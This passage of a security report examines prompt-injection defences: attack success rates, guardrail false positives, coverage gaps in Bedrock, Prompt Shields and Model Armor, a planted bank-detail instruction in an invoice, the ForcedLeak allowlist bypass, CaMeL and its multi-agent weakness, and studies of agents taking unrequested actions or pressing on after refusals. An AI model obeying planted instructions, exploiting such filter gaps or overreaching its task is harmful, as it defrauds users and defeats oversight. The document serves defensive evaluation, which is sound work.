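| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 1 | 0.5% |
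| | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 1 | 0.2% |
| | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta), newer Gray Swan test | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), newer Gray Swan test | 15 | 20.0% |

The Opus 4.5 results show why reports should include the number of attempts. The 4.7% success rate for a single attempt doesn't show that attackers succeed most of the time with 100 attempts, although that rate is still well below the 99% expected if attempts were independent. Results also depend heavily on the task. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding test, but attacks succeeded more than half the time when the model operated a screen, even with safeguards on.

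The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is easier to trust than any comparison with Opus 4.5, because Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were tested on the same attacks. According to TechFeed, the test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and replaced an older one on which Claude models were already close to the best possible score. If all 15 attempts come from this collection, the attacker can retry but can't learn from a refusal. The 2.0% would then measure how often repeated attempts with existing attacks succeed, and an attacker who adapts to Opus 5 could do better. Anthropic also helped develop the test, so it would be useful for other laboratories to repeat its comparison with OpenAI and Meta.

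The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an even better result in Anthropic's own software, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. "Solved" is too strong, because the scenarios weren't a random sample of what an attacker might try, and even a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The result is still encouraging for people who use that browser agent.

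Buyers can't make this comparison for every product. In a survey of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published rates for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta gave no such rates.

### When almost every request is harmless

To set thresholds for Anthropic's classifiers, Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, such as no more than 5% on single messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. With tighter limits, the same classifiers would have caught fewer jailbreaks.

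Even a guard much better than the one in the earlier example raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its guard detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. It catches 99 attacks but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Just under 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real.

In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the share of requests that are malicious, then

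share of alarms that are real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Perfect detection would add one real alarm to the 99. Reducing false positives makes a much bigger difference, as the table shows for the same million requests.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9.0% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 99 | 16.5% |
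| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 49.7% |

Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the guard declines to answer, 99% of honest requests still go through, and many users who are refused will rephrase. If a person has to review each alarm for two minutes, the million requests create about 337 hours of work. If an alarm leads to a closed account or a police report, the rate is indefensible, because 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

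Alarms that are mostly false can still be useful for deciding what to check next. In the example, a flagged request is about 98 times as likely to be malicious as an average one. If a second guard with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes checked only the 10,098 flagged requests, it would flag 98 attacks and about 100 harmless requests. Roughly half of its alarms would then be real. Anthropic's final design uses this principle. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the larger classifier, and the system would refuse about 500. The probe can use a low threshold for flagging because users never notice most of its false alarms.

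### Harmless requests with suspicious words

False positives are more likely for people whose work involves words that are common in attacks, such as security staff or chemistry teachers. Sharma and colleagues found that the improved classifiers increased refusals more on chemistry questions than on general traffic, so the 0.38% average understates the effect on chemists.

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test for this problem called NotInject. Its developers compared prompt injections with ordinary requests and picked out words that were much more frequent in the injections. After removing unsuitable ones, they had 113 trigger words. A language model then wrote harmless prompts containing one, two or three of these words, so any that a guardrail flags are false positives.

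*Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents a new guard called LLaDA-Guard, includes results on NotInject for several guards already in use.

| Guard | One trigger word | Two or three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 10.62% with three |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% with two, 3.54% with three |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% with two, 2.65% with three |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% with either |

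These guards did much better than the Protect AI detector, which rejected more than half of the harmless prompts in Li and colleagues' test. The gap may reflect a difference in purpose more than progress since 2024, because these guards mostly look for harmful content while the Protect AI detector looks for injections. The percentages imply that each group had 113 prompts, so Granite's rise to 10.62% is ten extra mistakes and Qwen3Guard's 3.54% is four prompts.

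A score of zero on NotInject is easy to get, because a guard that never flags anything would get one too. Google's ShieldGemma also scored zero. Before choosing ShieldGemma or LLaDA-Guard over Granite, a buyer would need to see how many attacks they catch at the same thresholds. A language model wrote the test sentences around a list of words, and they may not resemble what a company's staff type.

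Stricter protection doesn't always increase needless refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Better training can improve both by separating unsafe requests from harmless ones more clearly, which moving a threshold can't do. A company can find out what it would gain from a new guard by running the guard on its own traffic without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did with its final classifiers for a month, and then reading the requests the guard would have refused.

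## What an enabled guardrail setting proves

When a company says its guardrail is enabled, it may mean that the setting is on, that the guardrail runs on the traffic in question, that it can read the kind of content in that traffic, or that it stops attacks at a known rate. A settings page confirms only that the setting is on. The documentation for three widely used products, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Google's Model Armor, describes many ways a guardrail can be on and still not screen a particular request.

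### Detecting without blocking

All three products can detect an attack and let it through. In Foundry, a developer chooses whether Prompt Shields blocks an attack or only annotates it by adding a note to the response. One of Microsoft's sample responses shows a jailbreak that was detected but not filtered. Bedrock's equivalent is an option called "Detect (no action)", according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Model Armor's is "inspect only", which is the default when a company uses project-wide settings to connect Model Armor to Google's platform for Gemini models, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*.

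Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* advises customers to start by only inspecting requests, so that they can find out how many harmless ones the filter would block. But the guardrail stops nothing until somebody changes the setting, and if logging is also off, the trial produces no useful information either.

An application can also call Model Armor directly. In that case, Model Armor only returns a verdict, and the application's own code has to act on it.

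### Requests that skip the check

On Bedrock, a developer may have to use input tags to mark the part of a prompt that the prompt-attack filter should check. System prompts often begin by telling the model what role to play, and so do many attacks, so a filter that read the whole prompt could mistake the developer's instructions for an attack. If a developer calls a model through InvokeModel or its streaming version and leaves out the tags, Bedrock doesn't filter prompt attacks. The Converse API uses a different field for the same purpose, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, so code written for one API won't work unchanged with the other.

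Tags can also exclude too much content from checking. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes applications that check only the user's prompt, not search results or conversation history. That may reduce false positives, but a third party could plant an instruction in the unchecked search results.

The Gemini platform processes requests without Model Armor if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can expose unscreened prompts and responses. The alternative is to stop the assistant whenever the filter fails, which many companies wouldn't accept.

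How much protection is lost when an enabled filter doesn't run depends on the cause. If a filter misses 5% of attacks, random errors that make it skip 0.1% of requests raise that share only to about 5.1%. But if the filter isn't available in a region, every attack sent there gets through. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, by the testing-software company Promptfoo, notes that Model Armor's templates, Gemini integration and project-wide settings don't all cover the same locations.

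Long inputs can also cause checks to be skipped. Model Armor's prompt-injection filter has a limit of 65,536 tokens. If a text is longer and the filter finds no attack, it returns a result meaning "skipped" instead of "no match". An application that only looks for matches will treat both results as safe. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* give the limit as 2,000 tokens in May 2025, 10,000 from that July and 65,536 from August 2026. A company that tested a 30,000-token contract in July 2026 could have got a different result two months later without changing its settings.

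### What each product reads

The table compares the products' coverage of prompt attacks. The date after each entry is that of the vendor's guide or release note, and "not stated" means that the vendor's guides to the filter give no answer, although its other documentation might. The image entries for Bedrock come from AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*. The languages for Prompt Shields come from Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* and its length limits from Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*

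| | Bedrock Guardrails | Prompt Shields | Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed input | Yes, but two calling methods need input tags (27 June 2026) | Yes (5 June 2026) | Yes, each message separately (26 October 2026) |
| Retrieved documents | With those two methods, only text the developer tags (27 June 2026) | Yes, with the document-attack control on (5 June 2026) | Text in PDF, Office, CSV and TXT files (26 October 2026); retrieved data in some integrations (31 August 2026) |
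| Tool results | Not stated (27 June 2026) | Yes, if the developer selects that checkpoint (5 June 2026) | In some integrations (31 August 2026) |
| Images | PNG and JPEG, if the developer turns images on; prompt attacks in four regions (31 July 2026) | Not stated (5 June 2026) | JPEG, PNG and BMP, by direct call, one per request and without text; US and EU multi-regions only (26 October 2026) |
| Languages | Not stated (27 June 2026) | Eight tested (22 May 2026) | Nine tested (8 June 2025) |
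| Length limits | Text: not stated (27 June 2026). Images: 4 MB, and the first 100 words of any writing (31 July 2026) | 10,000 characters per prompt; five documents (December 2025) | 65,536 tokens; 4 MB per file or image (23 November 2026) |
| Text streamed before a check ends | Not stated (27 June 2026) | Not stated (5 June 2026) | Buffered and real-time modes, but what users see before a verdict is not stated (23 November 2026); the Gemini integration covers only non-streaming calls (31 August 2026) |

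Prompt Shields has separate controls for jailbreaks in user prompts and instructions planted in documents. A company could switch on only the first, truthfully report that Prompt Shields is enabled, and have no check on the documents its assistant reads. Spotlighting, the technique described earlier for marking outside text, is another option, off by default.

Model Armor's image screening entered preview on 25 June 2026 and has practical limits. People usually send a picture together with a typed question, but Model Armor's direct methods don't screen a picture sent with text, so a developer has to submit the two separately. Model Armor also doesn't screen images inside files. A scanned PDF is often a picture of each page, so the filter may find no text in it unless the scanner has added a text layer. Google Cloud supports images only through direct calls. Its ready-made integrations screen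 text, and one also screens documents.

Neither Microsoft's nor Google's list of tested languages includes Slovenian, in which Derner and Batistič found one of the largest gaps between typed requests and requests presented as images. Both companies say their guardrails may work less well in languages not on their lists.

Model Armor also keeps no memory of a conversation. Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* tells developers to submit only the user's latest message, without the history or the system prompt. If a user split a request into harmless-looking pieces across several messages, the filter would therefore check each piece separately.

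### A scanned invoice on Bedrock

Suppose the clerk's company runs its assistant on Bedrock in Frankfurt. An administrator has set the prompt-attack filter to block at high strength. The clerk uploads a JPEG scan of an invoice and asks the assistant to compare it with the order. Below the payment terms, the supplier has added a sentence telling the assistant to replace the bank details on file.

The filter checks the clerk's typed question, if the developer has tagged it, and correctly finds nothing wrong. By default it doesn't check the picture, because AWS enables the text option for each filter and leaves images off. A developer who copies AWS's sample code for image filtering will have the same gap, because the sample turns on image checks for sexual content, violence, hate and insults but sets the prompt-attack filter to text only.

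If the developer does turn on images for prompt attacks, the filter still evaluates only the first 100 words in the picture. An invoice can easily use those up on addresses, order numbers and a few lines of goods. If this one has 240 words and the planted sentence begins at the 180th, the filter never evaluates it. (AWS doesn't define the order in which it counts the words, so a company would have to test this with its own invoices.)

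| The scan and the setting for images | Does the prompt-attack filter read the planted sentence? |
|---|---|
| JPEG, images off (the default) | No |
| JPEG, images on, sentence at word 180 | No |
| JPEG, images on, sentence at word 40 | Yes, if the developer has marked the input for screening |
| The same, but in the Ireland region | No, because the image preview there leaves out prompt attacks |
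| PDF | Not as a picture, because the image filter takes only PNG and JPEG |

The prompt-attack filter is on and set to block at high strength in every row. Even when the filter scans the sentence, it may not flag the sentence as an attack. AWS defines prompt attacks as user prompts that try to override a developer's instructions or get around a model's safety training, and a supplier's note about bank details doesn't look much like either.

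The model receives the whole picture, so its training and system prompt are the next defence. If the model obeys the sentence and drafts a polite reply confirming the new account, the reply contains nothing that Bedrock's filters for hate, violence and similar content are meant to block. If the company has configured a filter for personal information, it might hide the account number, but the assistant may already have changed the record.

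The company can close much of this gap. Bedrock lets developers run a guardrail on any content without calling a model, so the developer could convert the writing in an image to text with OCR and submit all of it to the guardrail. This avoids the 100-word limit, though it depends on the OCR software picking up the same words as the model. The company should then put a harmless test instruction at the bottom of a sample invoice and check whether the filter flags it.

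### Detection rates in the documentation

None of the guides to these filters gives a detection rate for prompt attacks. AWS's release announcement for its image filters, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025), advertised that they could help block up to 88% of harmful multimodal content. That figure is presented as covering harmful content generally, so a filter that recognises violent pictures could contribute to it without detecting an instruction written on an invoice. The figure is also a best case, and it means little without the share of harmless pictures that the filters block.

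Microsoft warns more directly that Prompt Shields may miss attacks and flag legitimate prompts, and it tells developers to always add further layers of validation. The closest thing to a published miss rate is Hackett and colleagues' finding that the service missed about two in five unaltered injections in 2025.

A rate would also need to be reported with the threshold used. Model Armor can flag content at high confidence only, at medium and above, or at any level of suspicion. Google Cloud suggests medium for prompt injection in a first deployment, but high for Gemini Enterprise, its workplace assistant, to avoid false positives. Two companies with the same filter enabled could therefore catch different shares of attacks.

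The filter changes too. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists a new prompt-injection model on 25 May 2026, in version 3, and better detection of indirect injections on 12 November, in version 4. In most regions, templates that follow the "Stable" label moved to version 3 automatically in September. Choosing a version number doesn't completely freeze the filter, because Google has updated version 4 once without changing its number. These changes are probably improvements, but Google gives no figures for them, and a company's old test results may no longer apply.

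### Existence, design and operation

Auditors ask separately whether a control exists, whether its design would achieve its purpose if it operated as intended, and whether it did operate that way over a period of time. For example, many cloud companies give their customers SOC 2 reports. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over several months.

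Checking that the setting is enabled is an easy way to audit a rule that locks an account after five wrong passwords, but a guardrail needs more evidence.

| Auditor's question | Account lock | Guardrail against planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | The setting | The setting, and proof that the live assistant uses it |
| Is it well designed? | Five guesses are too few to find a good password | A list of every route by which outside text reaches the model, matched to what the filter reads; detection and false positive rates for each route |
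| Does it operate effectively? | Accounts with five failures were locked | Records that the filter ran and that the application acted on its verdicts; a count of skipped checks; new tests after each update |

Automated compliance tools mostly check whether a guardrail exists. Prowler, a cloud-security tool, has a rule called *Configure Prompt Attack Filter with the highest strength for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, which checks that the filter's strength is high. Datadog's *Bedrock Agent Guardrails should have the Prompt Attack filter enabled* is stricter, requiring the filter to block at high sensitivity for both text and images. Datadog's rule would have flagged the invoice assistant's default setting, but it wouldn't have revealed that the planted sentence came after the hundredth word, because it checks the configuration without sending an invoice. Kiteworks' description of guardrails as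 configuration settings is too broad as a general claim, but it is fair when a company's only evidence is a passing result from such a rule.

Logs are better evidence than the setting that a guardrail is running. AWS recommends recording prompts and tracking how often guardrails block or mask something. Any block is evidence that the filter runs on some traffic, and a rising number of blocks could indicate an attack. But a month with no blocks could mean that nobody attacked, that the filter missed every attack, or that it never ran. Sending a harmless test instruction through each route every day would help distinguish these cases.

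An auditor can also match the assistant's requests to the filter's records. If a million requests reached the model and the filter completed 990,000 checks on incoming content, 10,000 requests went unscreened. The auditor can then check whether those requests have something in common, such as a region or file type. Checking a small sample is much less reliable, because if 1% of requests skip the filter, a random sample of 60 has about a 55% chance of containing none of them.

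Even a complete set of records proves only that the filter ran. An account lock that doesn't lock an account after five wrong passwords is faulty, but a guardrail that scans an invoice and passes a planted instruction may have worked as its vendor intended, because the vendor never promised to catch everything. The auditor can judge a missed attack only against a target the company has set, such as catching 95% of a regularly updated set of attacks while blocking no more than 0.5% of real invoices.

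Whether a control is adequate also depends on its purpose. If the company wants to reduce the number of fraudulent invoices that staff have to deal with, a filter that catches 95% may be well designed. If it wants to ensure that no document can ever change a supplier's bank details without approval, the same filter isn't enough on its own, even with perfect logs. Burt and colleagues advise legal teams to ask for clear documentation of the controls that exist beyond guardrails, and an auditor with the stricter objective would have to start by asking for the same documentation.

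### OWASP, NIST and the EU AI Act

The OWASP Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, puts prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. Its entry, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, covers attacks by users and by third parties, including instructions hidden in images. Filtering inputs and outputs is one of the seven kinds of measure OWASP recommends. The others are restricting the model's role through its instructions, checking the format of its output with ordinary code, limiting its privileges, requiring human approval for high-risk actions, labelling content from outside sources, and testing the system with simulated attacks.

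An auditor can use OWASP's entry as a checklist, and an enabled filter would satisfy part of one item. OWASP doubts that any foolproof method of prevention exists, and it sets no detection rate for filters. It also doesn't say which other measures a company may leave out if its filter is good. The guidance is voluntary, so each company has to decide what counts as following it.

The March 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers generative AI and separates direct attacks by the person prompting the model from indirect prompt injection through outside content. It also sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, such as disrupting a service, corrupting its results or obtaining private information. These categories are useful for planning tests. A company that has tested its assistant only for leaks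 of customer data, for example, would see that it hasn't tested whether an invoice can corrupt a payment record.

NIST reviews defences against indirect injection, including training and filtering, and finds that none gives full protection. It suggests that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material, which is a reason not to rely on a filter alone. But NIST's document is a taxonomy and sets no pass mark, so two companies could classify an attack the same way and still disagree about whether a 2% success rate is acceptable.

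Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law, but it applies only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lives. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. The Act mentions measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err. An instruction planted by a supplier fits this description well, though a jailbreak by an authorised user fits it less clearly.

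These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An assistant that only compares invoices with orders probably falls outside both groups. If the company also used it to rank job applications, Article 15 would probably apply from December 2027.

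Article 15 requires security measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. It doesn't mention guardrails or set a maximum attack success rate. A provider could argue that a filter with a 2% miss rate is appropriate for an assistant if a recruiter reviews every recommendation it makes. That argument would be much harder to make for an assistant that rejects applicants automatically, even with the same filter and settings.

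## Controls outside the model

Suppose every check on the clerk's invoice has failed. The assistant has read the supplier's planted sentence and is trying to replace the bank details on file. A control outside the model, meaning a limit that ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output, can still stop it. Officials prefer such limits to filters, but the limits can also fail, and they don't address some harms.

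### Permissions

Least privilege means giving a program only the access that its task requires. The assistant has to read the order database to compare invoices with orders, so the company can give it an account that can only read orders. The database then rejects the assistant's attempt to change the bank details, because it checks the account's permissions without interpreting the invoice.

Many assistants, like Grafana's, instead act with the user's privileges, even when they follow planted instructions, as McKerchar explains in an article for the security company Sophos. If our clerk can edit supplier records, so can the assistant. The assistant therefore needs narrower permissions than the clerk. OpenAI similarly advises companies that authorization controls must remain effective when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

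Permissions can't prevent misuse of the access that the task requires, so the assistant could still tell the clerk that an inflated invoice matches the order. Permissions also can't stop a chatbot from giving a forbidden answer.

The table compares permissions with two other controls, a list of permitted destinations for outgoing data and a person's approval of important actions.

| What the model does after an attack | Narrow permissions | List of permitted destinations | Human approval |
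|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a supplier's bank details | Stop it if the account is read-only | No effect | Stops it if the person notices |
| Sends order data to an unknown server | Limit what it can send | Stops it | Stops it if the person notices |
| Tells the clerk that a false invoice is correct | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Gives a user a forbidden answer | No effect | No effect | No effect, unless someone reads every answer first |

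Narrow permissions take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which confines an agent to a restricted environment, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. If the clerk's company later wants the assistant to update delivery dates, an administrator has to add permission to edit that one field, and an administrator in a hurry might allow edits to the whole record instead.

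### A permitted address for five dollars

An outgoing allowlist specifies the addresses a system may send data to, and software blocks all others. It can stop theft even after the model has followed a planted instruction and read private records. But ForcedLeak, the attack on Salesforce's agents that Kiteworks cites, got past such a list. Noma disclosed the attack in September 2025.

The attack began with Web-to-Lead, a form that companies put on their websites to collect enquiries from potential customers. An outsider could write instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent followed those instructions as well as the employee's request. It looked up sensitive customer data and sent it out through an image, according to The Hacker News (2025).

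The allowlist should have blocked the last step, but one domain on it had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Salesforce's software would then allow data to be sent to the buyer.

The flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and affected organisations that had enabled Web-to-Lead, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes what attackers could have done with the flaw, so the case shows a serious weakness but not an actual theft. Salesforce responded by enforcing its list of trusted addresses and re-securing the expired domain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

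Like the repair to Grafana's renderer, this fix works however an attacker words the instruction. It doesn't protect against the next domain to lapse, but a simple program could check every day who owns each domain on the list and when its registration ends. Permitted services that outsiders also use, such as file-sharing sites, are a harder problem because the list can't distinguish the company's folder from an attacker's. A strict list also blocks a new supplier's website until someone adds it.

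### People who approve without reading

With human approval, the software holds an action until a person allows it. If our clerk phones the supplier before approving new bank details, the attack fails. The protection depends on the clerk examining the request, and there is good evidence that people often don't examine the requests they are given.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone proves little. In an experiment Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request partway through each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

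Anthropic published these figures to support "auto mode", a change to its product in which a classifier reviews each action and replaces most requests to the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, so a model-layer guardrail did far better than the people who were supposed to be the firmer control. The comparison may overstate the classifier's advantage, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and nobody had adapted the commands to get past it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

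In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or reject each action allowed 96 of the 238 unrequested ones. Thirty of those approvals were for a call to an airport to confirm a flight, which people may not have minded. Without that call, they allowed 66 of 204, or 32%. No attacker was involved, so the study measures how closely people supervise an overeager assistant and gives only indirect evidence about planted instructions.

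Another group in the study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked fewer of the unrequested actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered, but members chose "never" only 16 times. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully randomised one.

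Some approval requests don't give people enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script can look routine whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. One person it quotes had refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach.

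People may pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people read the plans, though they may reject them for reasons unrelated to safety. The clerk's company could require approval only for changes such as new bank details, and show the old and new account numbers side by side.

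### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to decide which agents need supervision. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

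An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check.

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads incoming mail, has access to the user's whole inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spam message could contain instructions to collect private emails and forward them to an attacker. The developer can prevent this by removing any one property. Email-Bot could read mail only from trusted senders, so it never receives the spam. It could run without private data, such as in a test environment, so it has nothing valuable to send. Or it could require a person to check any draft before it goes to an untrusted recipient.

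For a real email assistant, the restriction on sending is probably the most practical of the three. The user would have to check messages to new recipients, but the assistant could still summarise the whole inbox. Our clerk's assistant could similarly read invoices and orders but leave the clerk to send replies and change records.

The rule is most useful against data theft, which needs all three properties. An agent that reads web pages and sends messages but has no private data can still send abuse or spam if a page contains instructions to do so. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover spam, an agent's own mistakes, or less serious results of injection such as false information in a reply. It also warns that users may approve actions without checking them. Anthropic's experiment suggests that this is a serious weakness for any agent that has all three properties and sends its user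 many approval requests.

### CaMeL's two models

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, lets an agent keep all three properties but stops untrusted text from adding actions to its plan. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, use a similar example. CaMeL would handle it in five steps:

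1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program to read the channel, extract Bob's address and send him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the chat messages without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second model reads the messages and returns an address. This model has no tools, so a planted instruction can't make it send or delete anything.
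4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. The address inherits its label from the chat messages.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

If someone plants an instruction in the chat to forward the user's files, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards files. David C argues that a language model lacks a separation between instructions and data, and CaMeL builds that separation around the models.

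An attacker could still plant a false address for Bob, and the second model might return it. A policy against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would prevent this, but it would also block the legitimate task, because Bob's real address comes from the same source. The company could ask the user to confirm the address, but users may approve it without reading it.

CaMeL doesn't prevent jailbreaks, because it treats the user's request as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as one of three gaps, along with manipulated output and side channels. If the output is manipulated, our clerk might believe a false summary of an invoice even if the assistant took no forbidden action. Side channels are indirect signs, such as how long a program takes to run, that can reveal private information.

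### How many tasks CaMeL completes

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 harmless tasks involving email, banking, messaging and travel. Published accounts of CaMeL's performance on it vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. In an adapted run for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks (30%). The paper's own rival defence, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. Its developers had less reason to tune CaMeL than their own system, and their adaptation may have made CaMeL perform worse.

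Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report recent results for undefended models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They also built a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share each task, and ran 949 attacks on each model with and without CaMeL. The first column of figures below is for the original benchmark, and the other two are for the multi-agent version.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL on each agent |
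|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.3% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 22.7% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Most of these undefended models completed more than twice as many harmless tasks as CaMeL did in the SecureClaw test, but the two studies used different set-ups, so the difference doesn't measure how much CaMeL reduces task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this more directly by running the same five models with and without CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. On 112 tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

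Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool, and a company would have to do the same.

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on this test, adding CaMeL would reduce the number of completed tasks without measurably improving security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed against GPT-5.5. The reason to add CaMeL to a model like this is therefore to protect against attacks that the test didn't include.

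CaMeL also checks its policies only when the program reaches an action, so a long task can fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. In one of their examples, a security team forbids isolating a computer from the network without approval. If the program has no approval step, the software rejects it and shows the planning model which path broke the rule, so the model can repair the plan. The check simplifies loops to keep the number of possible states finite, so it may reject some safe programs.

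### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. In one test, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. One agent retrieved the records, which contained a planted instruction, and the coordinating agent passed a summary to a messaging agent. Each agent treated text returned by its own tools as untrusted, but the messaging agent received the summary as part of its instructions, which it treated as trusted. It sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to the coworker.

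Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the larger test worked this way. Only about nine of 4,745 attempts succeeded, but an attacker who knew about the weakness could target it. The researchers fixed it by sending instructions and data between agents separately and using ordinary software to keep text from tools out of the instructions. No attack succeeded after this change. On AssetOpsBench, the change lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

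### Agents that work from screenshots

An agent that operates a computer usually looks at a new screenshot before choosing each click, so anything written on the screen can influence its next step. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to prevent this. The planning model writes a program in advance, with branches for what might appear. For example, the program closes a cookie notice if there is one and otherwise continues. A separate vision-language model identifies what is on the screen and finds the buttons. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo.

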